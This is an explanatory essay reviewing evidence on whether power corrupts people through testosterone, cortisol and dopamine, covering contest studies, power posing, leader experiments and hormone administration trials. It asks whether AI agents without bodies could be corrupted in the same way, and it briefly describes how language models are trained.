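# Whether power corrupts through hormones and brain chemistry, and whether artificial agents could be corrupted without them

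## What a biological explanation of corruption by power has to show

The historian Lord Acton put an old claim in its best-known form when he wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. In recent decades psychologists and endocrinologists have looked for part of the cause in the body. Some propose that gaining power raises testosterone, or that testosterone makes people abuse the power they already have, perhaps only when the stress hormone cortisol is low. Others point to reduced stress among people in charge, or to dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use in learning from reward.

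If power makes people behave worse by changing their bodies, then an artificial agent without a body may be safe from the same decline. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the misconduct biology explains, and a hormone can contribute to misconduct without explaining much of it.

### Power, status and corruption

Power is control over what others receive or suffer, with little need for their consent. *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), a review of research on rank in organisations, defines it in nearly the same way, as asymmetric control over valued resources. The resource can be something people want, such as a promotion, or want to avoid, such as punishment, but it has to matter to them. A manager who picks the staff for a prestigious project has power only over employees who would like to be on it, and has less power if they can find equally good work elsewhere.

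Status is rank or respect that others grant. Status and power often occur together, since people entrust budgets to colleagues they respect and sometimes come to respect whoever holds the budget. But a person may have one without the other, like a retired judge who is greatly respected but has nothing to hand out, or a permit official who has considerable power but whom nobody admires. The difference matters here because much hormone research concerns contests for rank. A finding about people who have just won a match is at best a finding about status, and applying it to someone who controls other people's pay requires a further argument.

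Corruption is the use of power for personal gain against a norm that binds the holder or that the holder had accepted. On this definition, a leader who takes a larger share that everyone considers proper is not corrupt, and neither is one who bends a rule to help a stranger. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar definition and points out that evidence from real offices is hard to interpret because people already inclined to corruption may be the ones who seek power. Officials would then behave worse than other people even if holding office changed no one. Hormones add to the problem because officeholders would have high levels of any hormone that drives people to compete for rank, whether or not it affected their honesty. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

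### Testosterone, cortisol and dopamine

Testosterone is a steroid hormone made from cholesterol. In men, the testes make most of it, on a signal from the pituitary gland at the base of the brain. The ovaries make smaller amounts, and the adrenal glands add a little, mostly by making weaker hormones that other tissues convert into testosterone. Most testosterone in the blood is attached to proteins. According to StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, the small free portion acts on tissues by binding to receptors inside cells and changing which proteins the cells make. High levels also act on the brain to slow further production.

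Cortisol comes from the outer layer of the adrenal glands. The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, controls its release by signalling the pituitary, which signals the adrenals. *Physiology, Cortisol*, a chapter in the same reference work, describes cortisol as the principal stress hormone, which affects blood sugar, the breakdown of protein and fat, the immune system and the circulation.

Dopamine works over much shorter distances. Nerve cells, many of them in the midbrain, release it onto receptors on other nerve cells. It contributes to motivation and to learning which actions bring reward. Testosterone influences dopamine signalling, so a theory about one of the three may partly be a theory about another.

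### Mediators, moderators and mere accompaniments

A mediator is a step through which a cause works. Testosterone would be a mediator of corruption if power raised it and the higher level then made people behave worse. A moderator makes another cause's effect larger or smaller without being a step in it. A person's usual testosterone level would be a moderator if it changed how much power corrupted them. Power might also raise testosterone and separately make people behave worse, in which case the hormone would accompany the corruption without contributing to it.

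A single study can involve more than one of these roles. Mead et al. (2018) proposed narcissism as the link between power and corruption, which makes it a candidate mediator. They treated testosterone as an attribute that may predispose some people to the effect, which makes it a moderator.

How far an agent without hormones would escape the effect of power depends on which role the hormone plays. If a hormone carried the whole effect, the agent would escape it entirely. If the hormone only amplified the effect, the agent would escape the amplification but might still be affected the way people with low hormone levels are. If the hormone only accompanied the effect, its absence would change nothing.

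A claim of mediation therefore requires researchers to show separately that power changes the hormone and that the hormone changes conduct. Giving some people power and finding that their hormone levels and conduct change together doesn't show that the hormone affects conduct, because power might have changed each by its own route. The two would then be correlated even if the hormone did nothing.

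The size of each link matters as well, because two real but modest effects can combine into a negligible one. In the simplest case, where both effects are linear, the mediated effect is their product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that power raised testosterone by 0.3 standard deviations and that each standard deviation of testosterone raised misconduct by 0.1 standard deviations. Power would then raise misconduct through testosterone by 0.03 standard deviations, which almost no laboratory study could detect.

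### What each kind of hormone study can prove

Studies of basal levels measure a person's usual hormone concentration before the experiment. They can show that people with high levels behave differently or respond differently to power, which makes them useful for finding moderators, but they cannot show that the hormone is responsible. Bendahan and colleagues argue for a causal interpretation because basal testosterone is stable and heritable; in the leaders they studied, measurements on two occasions correlated at 0.85. This rules out the possibility that misconduct in the experiment produced the hormone level, but a third factor, such as other inherited traits that accompany high testosterone, could still explain the association.

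Reactivity studies measure the change in a hormone after an event, such as winning a contest. When researchers assign the event at random, a difference in hormone change between the groups is good evidence that the event caused it, as the link from power to hormone requires. Reactivity is much weaker evidence for the link from hormone to conduct, because conduct can also change hormone levels. Confrontations and competitions temporarily raise testosterone, according to the review *Stress, hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis, hypothalamic-pituitary-gonadal axis, and aggression*.

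Only an administration study, which gives some participants the hormone and others a placebo, can firmly show that the hormone changes behavior, but such a study doesn't test whether power changes people's levels of it.

Aggression is different from corruption, but researchers have studied its relation to testosterone for much longer, and the three designs produce different results. Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?*, pooled the published results from each design. The figures are correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

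| Type of study | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal level | 0.054 (0.028 to 0.080) | 0.071 (0.041 to 0.101) | 0.002 (−0.041 to 0.044) |
| Reactivity | 0.108 (0.041 to 0.174) | 0.162 (0.076 to 0.246) | 0.010 (−0.090 to 0.109) |
| Administration | 0.046 (−0.015 to 0.108) | 0.055 (−0.013 to 0.122) | 0.012 (−0.140 to 0.163) |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Even for reactivity in men, the largest correlation in the table, that share is under 3%. Only the administration studies could settle causation, and they found no statistically significant effect. Their confidence interval includes effects as large as the overall basal and reactivity correlations, so they make a strong causal effect unlikely but don't rule out a weak one. Many of the underlying studies were also too small. Geniole and colleagues estimated that detecting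 even an optimistic basal correlation in men would take about 604 participants, but the average sample had 117.

Studies that administer testosterone also have problems. The usual dose for women raises testosterone to around 2,000% above baseline, far more than a promotion could, so its effects are poor evidence about promotions. Recent single-dose studies in men raise it by 50 to 100%. Another problem is relying on self-reports, which expectation can distort. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males*, a meta-analysis of experiments, based the positive result in its title on such reports. In a small 1994 Finnish trial included in the meta-analysis, the nine men on placebo reported more irritability and anger than the nine who took testosterone.

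### A model of breaking a norm

To see where biology could enter the decision itself, it helps to write the decision down. Bendahan and colleagues do this with a short model, on which they also built an experiment. A leader chooses an amount x to take, and the leader's utility, or overall benefit, is

U = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Here L is what the leader starts with and l is the leader's gain from each unit taken. The norm, n, is the most that the relevant group accepts as justified. The discomfort that a leader with power p feels for each unit taken beyond the norm is c(p), and max(x − n, 0) is the amount taken beyond the norm, or zero if the leader stays within it. The followers together lose more per unit than the leader gains, so taking also reduces the combined total.

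Each unit the leader takes adds l up to n, and l − c(p) after that. The leader therefore breaks the norm when l exceeds c(p), and otherwise stops at n. Because the felt penalty is the same for every unit past n, a leader who breaks the norm at all will take as much as the position allows. Real people often stop partway, which the model could reflect if the penalty rose with each unit.

This example combines the payoffs from the experiment with invented felt costs. The leader starts with 100 points and three followers have 70 each. The leader may take nothing, one unit or three, and the accepted level is n = 0. Each unit gives the leader 50 points and takes 60 from the followers in total. If c(p), the felt cost per unit, is 70, taking one unit is worth 100 + 50 − 70 = 80 to the leader, less than the 100 for taking nothing. If more power lowers c(p) to 30, taking one unit is worth 120 and taking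 three is worth 100 + 150 − 90 = 160. The leader then takes three and ends with 250 points, the followers are left with 10 each, and the group's total falls from 310 to 280.

The step from 70 to 30 needs explaining. Bendahan and colleagues assume that felt cost falls as power rises, citing earlier psychological work in which powerful people were less attentive to norms and to other people's suffering. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't identify what lowers the felt cost, which could be a hormone, a sense of entitlement, or simply distance from the people affected.

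Biology could corrupt a leader in two ways. It could lower c, for instance by making the leader worse at reading other people's feelings or less sensitive to punishment. It could also raise the value the leader places on the gain. We can represent this by multiplying l by a weight v, so that the leader breaks the norm when v·l exceeds c(p). Bendahan and colleagues suggest that testosterone may do both. Reduced stress would mainly affect c, if dread is part of what makes breaking a norm unpleasant, and dopamine would mainly affect v.

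The same misconduct can also occur without any change in c or v. If the gain per unit rises from 50 points to 80 for the leader with a felt cost of 70, taking one unit yields 100 + 80 − 70 = 110 and taking three yields 100 + 240 − 210 = 130, so the leader takes all three. Similarly, a leader with a felt cost of 30 whose position allows only one unit will take three when that option is added, with no change in character or chemistry. These are incentive effects, which are changes in conduct that result from changed payoffs or options, whatever the agent is made of. Someone who saw only the missing points could not tell an incentive effect from a fall in felt cost.

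Power and incentives are hard to separate even in principle, because having more options is part of having more power. Bendahan and colleagues count both the number of followers and the number of available choices as power. Some of what people call the corrupting effect of power must therefore be an effect of incentives, and a biological explanation has to account for the rest. The balance of gains and losses still matters for an agent without hormones wherever it has something to gain, and its lack of a body does not determine how large either is.

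### How a language model is trained

The artificial agents in question are mostly language models, and their dispositions come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a base model on an enormous body of data, much of it from the internet. For text, the model learns to predict what comes next in a document. Post-training then adjusts the model using examples of good responses and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model has to simulate the people and characters in human writing to predict it. They call these simulated characters personas, and argue that post-training mostly refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users meet.

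## Does gaining power raise testosterone?

If power affects conduct partly through testosterone, then gaining power must raise testosterone. Most of the evidence for this comes from reactivity studies, which compare the winners and losers of contests such as tennis matches, wrestling bouts and computer games. Winning a match is not the same as gaining power, but two theories about rank give reasons to expect a hormonal response to it.

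### The challenge hypothesis and the biosocial theory of status

John Wingfield and colleagues first proposed the challenge hypothesis in 1990 for bird species in which males pair with one female and help to raise the young. *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2016) explains that the hypothesis describes three levels of testosterone. The level is low outside the breeding season. When the season starts, it rises to a breeding baseline that supports sperm production and mating behaviour. It rises again, towards the physiological maximum, when males compete with each other, then falls back because a male that stayed at the maximum would neglect its young, risk more injuries and resist disease less well. *Human social neuroendocrinology* (Geniole and Carré) reviews similar findings in other animals. In California mice, for example,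 testosterone rises after a male defeats an intruder.

The biosocial theory of status, which Allan Mazur proposed in the 1970s and later developed with Alan Booth, puts more emphasis on who wins. It grew out of research on male rhesus monkeys, whose testosterone rose when they became dominant in a group and fell when they became subordinate. Mazur's theory extends this to a loop in which winning raises testosterone, the higher level encourages the winner to defend the new rank or compete for a better one, and further wins raise testosterone again. According to the theory, losing lowers testosterone, which encourages losers to give way and avoid more losses.

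Neither theory implies that a person who holds power securely will have high testosterone for years. Under the challenge hypothesis, testosterone should be high while others are contesting the person's position and drop once they stop. Under the biosocial theory, gaining a post should raise testosterone, but keeping it high would presumably take further victories.

### Winners and losers

In 1980 Mazur and a colleague reported that male tennis players' testosterone rose after a decisive victory compared with a defeat, and a small study of university wrestlers soon found much the same. But exercise also raises testosterone, and winners and losers may exert themselves differently. In 1989 Gladue and colleagues avoided this problem by having men play a reaction-time game and deciding at random who would win. They again found higher testosterone in the winners.

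In 2006, John Archer combined 12 such results and found that winners' testosterone rose an average of 0.31 standard deviations more than losers' did. The difference was larger in laboratory contests (0.38) than in sport (0.05). A decade later, Geniole and colleagues combined 60 results from more than 2,500 people. They found a smaller average difference, and this time it was larger in sport than in the laboratory.

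| Contests | Number of results | D (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.31) |
| Outside the laboratory | 27 | 0.43 (0.21 to 0.64) |
| In the laboratory | 33 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| In the laboratory, men | 22 | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.26) |
| In the laboratory, women | 11 | −0.04 (−0.22 to 0.14) |
| Players decided the outcome | 36 | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.52) |
| Researchers rigged the outcome | 23 | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |

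In percentage terms, testosterone rose by about 8% in winners and hardly changed in losers.

The rigged contests provide the best evidence on whether winning raises testosterone. When players decide the result themselves, the winners may be fitter, better prepared or more confident than the losers, and any of these differences could affect their hormones. Rigging the result removes this problem, and in rigged contests the testosterone difference between winners and losers almost vanished. None of the studies outside the laboratory rigged the result, so their figure, the largest in the table, is the weakest evidence about causation.

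If testosterone responds to what is at stake, laboratory games will understate the effect, because a student who loses a rigged button-pressing game loses much less than an athlete beaten in front of a crowd. *Tandem Androgenic and Psychological Shifts in Male Reproductive Effort* offers some support for this. In one experiment, the researchers manipulated who won a rowing race, and the testosterone of winners and losers diverged clearly (p = 0.002), though the analysis covered only 38 men.

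Small samples weaken this literature. Geniole and colleagues calculated that a study would need 1,102 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the average laboratory effect, but most of the studies they pooled had fewer than 100 participants. They also found more statistically significant results than studies of this size should produce, which may mean that some researchers never published their null results.

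Mazur's loop also requires that the rise in testosterone after a win lead people to compete again, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment that Geniole and Carré review, a rise in testosterone predicted willingness to face the same opponent again, but only among losers. In another, it predicted willingness to face a new opponent, but only among people who had won decisively. Winning can certainly affect what people do next. In *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, Smith and Dukas (2024) describe an experiment in which they randomly assigned people to win or lose a round of a shooting game, and the winners did better in the next round. They found the same pattern with a reading test. But increased confidence could explain both results without testosterone.

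### Narrow victories

The average effect may be small because some victories raise testosterone and others lower it. Wu, Eisenegger and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition*, tested whether the margin of victory determines which happens. They had 166 men play Tetris for 15 minutes. Each man believed he was playing against another in the next room for an engraved trophy and a chocolate bar, but the researchers had already decided who would win and by how much. Clear winners saw that their opponent had scored 30% of their own total. Narrow winners saw that they had won by 11 points, when the average score was nearly 4,000.

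Neither winning nor the margin had a significant overall effect on testosterone. The men's average started at about 150 picograms per millilitre of saliva. It rose by 2.6 after clear wins, 1.8 after clear losses and 2.3 after narrow losses, and fell by 4.5 after narrow wins. The researchers found a significant reversal only when they split the men by their cortisol levels before the game. In the half with higher cortisol, testosterone fell by about 9% in narrow winners and barely changed in clear winners or narrow losers.

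An earlier study of women by Zilioli and colleagues also found higher testosterone after close defeats than after close victories. They suggested that a close result leaves the ranking unsettled, so the loser has a good chance of overturning it and benefits from the urge to try, while the winner does better to avoid a rematch. They called this the status instability hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, the biosocial theory is wrong about the kind of victory that often puts people in office, such as a close election or a promotion won against a well-matched rival. The evidence for the hypothesis is weak. Only 18 of the men with higher cortisol were narrow winners, Wu and colleagues had not predicted that the reversal would occur only in the higher-cortisol half, and narrow defeats did not raise testosterone as the hypothesis says they should. But if the theory is revised so that testosterone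 may rise, fall or stay the same after a win, depending on the margin and on a second hormone, it becomes much harder to refute and offers little basis for predicting how testosterone will change in a newly appointed head of department.

### The power-posing experiments

In *Power Posing*, Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) tried to produce the bodily effects of power without a contest. They randomly assigned 26 women and 16 men to hold either two expansive poses, such as sitting with feet up on a desk, or two closed poses with limbs drawn in, for one minute each. The participants thought the study was about where to place electrodes for a heart recording, and an experimenter arranged their bodies by hand. They gave saliva samples before posing and about 17 minutes afterwards.

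Testosterone rose after the expansive poses and fell after the closed ones, an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.34. Cortisol fell after the expansive poses and rose after the closed ones, with an effect equivalent to 0.43. In the expansive group, 86% of people accepted an even bet of $2, compared with 60% in the closed group. The expansive group also reported feeling more powerful, with an average rating of 2.57 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.83. Carney and colleagues concluded that someone could "instantly become more powerful" by posing for two minutes. That was a strong conclusion to draw from 42 people and a testosterone result that only just reached significance. The experimenter also knew which poses each participant held and could have unintentionally influenced them.

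In 2015 a team of economists and psychologists from Zurich, Stockholm and Dartmouth College published a replication with 200 participants, enough to give a better than 95% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. A computer gave the instructions, so the experimenter did not know who was in which group. People again felt more powerful after expansive poses, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the hormonal effects did not reappear. The change in testosterone was 4.1 picograms per millilitre lower after expansive poses than after closed ones, with a confidence interval from 9.8 lower to 1.6 higher. Neither cortisol nor risk-taking differed significantly between the groups.

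Unlike in the original study, participants in the replication held each pose for three minutes and knew that the researchers were interested in posture and hormones. The longer poses might have been uncomfortable enough to cancel the effect, so the team repeated the analysis using only participants who had found the poses comfortable, and the results hardly changed.

Kristopher Smith and Coren Apicella then combined posing with a real contest. According to Pacific Standard's *Power Poses May Not Work After All*, they had 247 men compete physically and randomly assigned winners and losers to expansive, neutral or closed poses. On average, the type of pose did not affect either hormone or feelings of power. Losers' testosterone fell after expansive poses, but the abstract of *Winners, losers, and posers* treats this as preliminary because the effect was small and the researchers had made many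 comparisons.

By this time Cuddy's TED talk on the subject had drawn tens of millions of views. On 25 September 2016 Carney posted a statement that, according to Fortune (2016), called the evidence against power poses "undeniable" and described flaws in the original study. Carney says in the statement, reproduced in Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author*, that the contrary evidence had been mounting since early 2015.

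Robert Körner and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments on posture in 2022. Their search found more than 24,000 potentially relevant studies. They kept only those that randomly assigned people to postures (Medical Xpress, 2022). According to an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, posture affects how people feel but not their physiology, and its effect on behaviour remains unclear. The effect on feelings is also hard to interpret because, as the German science news service idw points out, few of the experiments included people who held neither an expansive nor a closed pose. Expansive poses may make people feel strong, or closed ones may make them feel weak.

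People can therefore feel more powerful without any detectable change in testosterone. This doesn't rule out an effect of power itself, because the poses in these experiments, such as putting one's feet on a desk, gave participants no control over anyone else.

### People who hold leadership posts

A more direct approach is to measure people who already have subordinates, as van der Meij, Schaveling and van Vugt (2016) did in *Basal testosterone, leadership and dominance*. They took saliva from 125 men working for companies in the Netherlands, of whom 82 were managers, typically with eight or nine subordinates, and 43 supervised nobody. The managers averaged 188 picomoles of testosterone per litre and the others 176, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for age and time of day (p = 0.13). Among the managers, testosterone was also unrelated to income, position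 in the hierarchy and number of subordinates.

They then combined these results with earlier ones, for a total of nine studies and 1,103 people. The correlation between basal testosterone and leadership was 0.007, with a confidence interval from −0.077 to 0.091. It was 0.061 in men and −0.035 in women, and neither differed significantly from zero.

A correlation near zero is evidence against both power raising testosterone and men with high testosterone seeking power. Either effect would raise leaders' testosterone levels, so neither can be large unless something else, such as a preference for less domineering candidates, offsets it. A positive correlation would not have shown which effect was responsible.

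This result has limits. Most of the earlier studies used students, and some defined a leader as whoever housemates or teammates ranked highest, which is closer to status than to power. The Dutch study was also too small to be conclusive. Van der Meij and colleagues estimated that they would have needed about 408 men for a difference of the size they observed to reach significance, though they doubted that so small a difference would mean much. An earlier study of 78 male executives had found a correlation of 0.22 between testosterone and number of subordinates, although this held only for executives with low cortisol. When van der Meij and colleagues pooled that study with their own managers, the correlation was 0.12, not significantly different from zero.

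One finding by Van der Meij and colleagues suggests that testosterone may have more to do with pursuing a position than with having one. Among men without subordinates, those with more testosterone described their leadership style as more authoritarian, but there was no such relationship among managers. They compare this with research on olive baboons, in which high-ranking males have no more testosterone than subordinates while the hierarchy is stable, but aggressive high-ranking males do have more when it is unstable. This roughly fits the challenge hypothesis. If the same is true of managers, their testosterone depends less on how much power they have than on whether someone is trying to take it away.

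### Why a contest is a poor substitute for years in office

In contest studies, researchers usually take the last sample within an hour. Wu and colleagues took theirs 20 minutes after the game ended. A rise that fades by the evening could hardly explain how an official behaves over a ten-year career, unless the official kept winning contests or each rise left some lasting change.

The body may also produce brief surges in testosterone and lasting changes in different ways. Testosterone can rise within minutes of a challenge. Geniole and Carré argue that this is too fast for the usual signal from the pituitary gland, which takes an estimated 40 to 70 minutes to make the testes release the hormone. They think adrenaline and noradrenaline, which the adrenal glands release in emergencies, probably act on the testes directly. A person's usual level depends on the slower pituitary signal, so even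 a large and reliable surge after victory would not show that years in power raise that level.

Winning a laboratory game also differs from gaining power, because the winner gets a trophy but no say over what the loser earns. An official who grants permits controls what other people receive, often for years, and may never face a rival. Many people come to power without anything like a fight. Smith and Dukas note that social rank among adult humans depends less on physical strength than it does in other species, and more on competence, social skill and conventions such as job titles.

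A better test would follow candidates for the same posts from before selection until at least a year afterward, and compare those who narrowly got the job with those who narrowly missed it. For now, the evidence that gaining power raises testosterone is modest and limited to men who have just won a contest. Their testosterone rises by about 9% on average, and much of that may reflect which men tend to win rather than an effect of winning. The results for women are too inconsistent to establish even a brief rise, and there is no good evidence that holding power keeps testosterone high in either sex.

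## Does testosterone make people abuse power?

Even if gaining power has little effect on a person's testosterone, the level they already have could affect how they use power. Testosterone would then be a moderator, and people who started with high levels would be most at risk of abusing power. The main evidence comes from Bendahan and colleagues, who gave students real control over other students' earnings.

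### Leaders who divide the money

The two experiments were based on the dictator game, in which a leader decides how to split some money and the followers have to accept the decision. This is much closer to having power than winning a match or holding a pose is, because the followers lose money if the leader takes more, and they can't prevent it.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about payouts, knowing that the followers were in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The leader could instead choose 210 points for everyone. A third option, which the researchers classed as antisocial, gave the leader 50 points more than the default and cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had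 a fourth, "very antisocial" option, which gave them 150 points more and cost the followers 180. Leaders with more power had three followers instead of one, four options instead of three, or both.

With one follower and three options, leaders had an estimated 39% chance of making an antisocial choice. Adding two followers raised this to 61%, adding the fourth option instead raised it to 59%, and adding both raised it to 78%. These results show selfishness more clearly than corruption, since nobody had agreed beforehand on how much a leader should take. The researchers didn't measure testosterone in this experiment.

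### Breaking a norm they had endorsed

The second experiment dealt with both problems. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the students which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81% named the default, 16% the equal split, and 3% the antisocial option. Everyone then heard the results, so leaders who later chose the antisocial option knew they were breaking a norm that nearly all of them had endorsed.

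The 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five, with 100 points now worth $2. All of them started with one follower and three options, and 96 kept these throughout. The other 72, chosen at random, gained two more followers in the second stage and the very antisocial option in the third.

Leaders who had not themselves called the antisocial option responsible broke their own norm when they made an antisocial choice. Extra power raised the share who did so at least once in the last two stages from 53% to 81%. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but extra power affected them about as much as it affected anyone else.

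More than half of the low-power leaders, who had a single follower and no new options, also broke the norm, so much of the misconduct in this experiment occurred without any increase in power.

### How much testosterone added

About three weeks before the game, the researchers measured testosterone in the students' morning saliva. They defined corruption as the increase in a leader's antisocial choices from one stage to the next, which separates the effect of power from the selfishness the leader started with.

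Extra power increased this growth by 1.91 in leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average, and by 0.81 in leaders one standard deviation below (p < 0.001 in both cases). These numbers are on the statistical model's own scale, so they don't translate directly into points or percentages, but they can be compared with each other. Power had more than twice the effect at high testosterone, and still had a clear effect at low testosterone.

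The coefficients that Bendahan and colleagues report give a simple formula. If T is a leader's testosterone in picograms per millilitre of saliva, then

effect of power = 0.70 + 0.92 × T/100

The average leader had a T of 72, which gives an effect of 1.36. Setting T to zero reduces the effect to 0.70, about half as much. This is a rough extrapolation, because no leader had a T of zero and the 0.70 is only borderline statistically significant. But it suggests that testosterone amplified an effect that power had anyway. Among leaders who received no extra power, testosterone did not significantly predict an increase in antisocial choices.

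The effect of testosterone is also hard to separate from sex. "High" testosterone here means one standard deviation above average, about 132 picograms, and "low" means one below, about 12. Men in the sample had more than five times as much testosterone as women, so comparing high with low largely means comparing men with women. The analysis allowed for a general difference between the sexes in how fast antisocial choices grew, and it found no significant difference in how power or testosterone affected men and women. But with only 168 leaders, such tests can easily miss a real difference. If power affected men more for a reason unrelated to testosterone, such as upbringing, part of that difference would look like an effect of testosterone.

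### More power or better payoffs?

The leaders with more power also faced different payoffs. The very antisocial option raised the most a leader could gain over the default from 50 points to 150. Adding followers spread the same total harm across more people. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person, and compare this to stealing from taxpayers, who each lose very little. They kept the total harm constant because raising it with the number of followers would have meant raising the leader's gain too.

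So part of the result could be an incentive effect. For example, a leader who dislikes breaking any norm as much as losing 100 points would refuse to break one for 50 points but would do it for 150.

The timing in the second experiment fits this reading fairly well. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose antisocially in all five rounds of a stage was 20% at the start. It rose to 25% when the leader gained followers, a change just short of statistical significance, and then to 39% when the lucrative option arrived. For low-power leaders it stayed between 13% and 15%. In the first experiment, however, extra followers had mattered as much as the extra option, so the size of the payoff can't be the whole explanation. Spreading the harm across more followers might account for the rest, or controlling more people might have changed how leaders thought.

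Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used the same design with 177 leaders and also measured how they reasoned about moral dilemmas. Having more payout options made leaders act more in their own interest, but not by changing their moral reasoning. Having more followers made their reasoning less principled, and there was suggestive evidence that this made them more self-interested. More options may therefore increase self-interested behavior mainly by letting leaders take more, while more followers may also change how leaders think.

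The same ambiguity affects the testosterone result. Bendahan and colleagues expected testosterone to matter partly because earlier research had linked it to greater sensitivity to reward. If so, leaders with high testosterone may have reacted more strongly to the chance of an extra 150 points, and would have done the same without followers. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from an effect of having followers, because every high-power leader received both the followers and the better option.

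### Entitlement in people told they were the boss

Mead, Baumeister and colleagues, in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, looked for a psychological process through which testosterone and power might lead to misconduct. They measured testosterone in participants' saliva, then told them they had earned the top score on leadership tests. About half learned that they would be the "Boss" in a group task, who could instruct and evaluate subordinates and divide the group's earnings. The others learned that everyone would have equal control and equal pay. While waiting for the task, which never took place, participants filled in questionnaires about narcissism and their willingness to misuse power, for example by taking credit for a subordinate's idea.

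In the 192 people analysed, being the boss increased willingness to misuse power among those with high testosterone (p = 0.008) but not among those with low testosterone (p = 0.77). The difference between these effects was narrowly significant (p = 0.039). High-testosterone bosses also scored higher on the part of the narcissism questionnaire that covers entitlement and exploiting others, but the interaction between power and testosterone was not significant (p = 0.091), so there is only weak evidence that entitlement explains the result. Feeling superior or admiring oneself did not explain it either.

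The agreement between these studies is weaker than it looks because the two teams defined "high testosterone" differently. Mead and colleagues compared each person with others of the same sex. Bendahan and colleagues used the absolute level and argue that comparing people within each sex answers a different question. A woman with 52 picograms per millilitre would count as high in Mead's study but well below average in Bendahan's. The findings also differ for people with low testosterone. Power had no detectable effect on those who expected to be boss in Mead's study, but it had a clear effect on the leaders who divided money in Bendahan's.

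Admitting on a questionnaire that one might bend the rules is also weaker evidence of abusing power than taking money from someone. The bosses never got to use their power, and they felt only slightly more powerful than the others, rating themselves 63 out of 100 on average, compared with 55. Mead and colleagues themselves describe the manipulation as relatively weak.

### Rugby players who moved up

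Another study followed the same people as they rose through a real hierarchy. In *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases*, Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023) tested members of a Japanese university rugby team, where rank depends strictly on seniority. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 1,000 yen and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers subtracted the smallest offer a player would accept from the offer he made to others. A low score meant he demanded a lot and offered little, which they interpreted as dominance.

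Thirty players took part twice, two years apart. When they were junior, those with more testosterone tended to be more yielding, but two years later those with more testosterone were more dominant. Their average testosterone had not changed significantly, so rising hormone levels did not cause the change in their behaviour. This fits the idea that testosterone encourages whatever behaviour suits a person's rank, such as deference from a newcomer and toughness from a senior player.

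The result is suggestive, but the study included only 30 men, and the pattern appeared only in the combined score, not consistently in the offers or demands that made it up. As the players became more senior, they also became two years older and more experienced. Most importantly, seniority on a team is a form of status, and driving a hard bargain breaks no rule, so the study did not directly test abuse of power. Inoue and colleagues caution against overestimating the hormone's role, since the players generally behaved more dominantly towards juniors in any case.

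### Giving people testosterone

In all of these studies, the researchers measured the testosterone that people already had. Early experiments that administered the hormone produced contradictory results.

Zak, Kurzban and colleagues (2009), in *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, gave 25 men testosterone gel on one occasion and a placebo on another. On testosterone, the men's average offer fell from $5.08 to $4.63 out of $10. Generosity, which the researchers defined as the offer minus the smallest amount the same man would accept, fell by 27%. The men also played a dictator game, which is more relevant to power because the recipient could not refuse. They gave $3.34 on testosterone and $3.56 on placebo, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.86).

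In *Prejudice and truth about the effect of testosterone on human bargaining behaviour*, Eisenegger, Naef and colleagues (2010) found the opposite in women. They gave 60 women either testosterone under the tongue or a placebo, and four hours later the women made offers in the ultimatum game. The testosterone group offered an average of 3.90 units out of ten, compared with 3.40 in the placebo group. Eisenegger and colleagues suggest that testosterone made the women more concerned about their status, so they made fairer offers to avoid the small humiliation of being turned down.

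The women's beliefs mattered at least as much as the hormone itself. Those who thought they had taken testosterone, whether or not they had, offered 0.92 units less than those who thought they had taken the placebo. They may have felt that the hormone excused them, or selfish women may have blamed the hormone afterwards. Either way, testosterone could appear to cause bad behaviour because people already believe it does.

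Other results were just as mixed. In the trust game, one player chooses how much money to send to another, the amount triples, and the second player chooses how much to return. Boksem and colleagues found that women given testosterone sent less and returned more. Dreher and colleagues found that men given testosterone punished stingy offers more severely but also rewarded generous ones more. Kopsida and colleagues (2016), in *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game*, found a weak tendency for participants given testosterone to accept unfair offers more often.

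In *Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior through impacting choice consistency in healthy males*, Kutlikova, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave 190 men either testosterone or a placebo and had them learn by trial and error which of two symbols was more likely to pay out. The men earned money for themselves in some rounds and for a charity in others. Those on placebo did relatively better for the charity when two observers were watching than when they were alone, but those on testosterone did not. If testosterone weakens the wish to look good to observers, public oversight might restrain some powerful people less than others.

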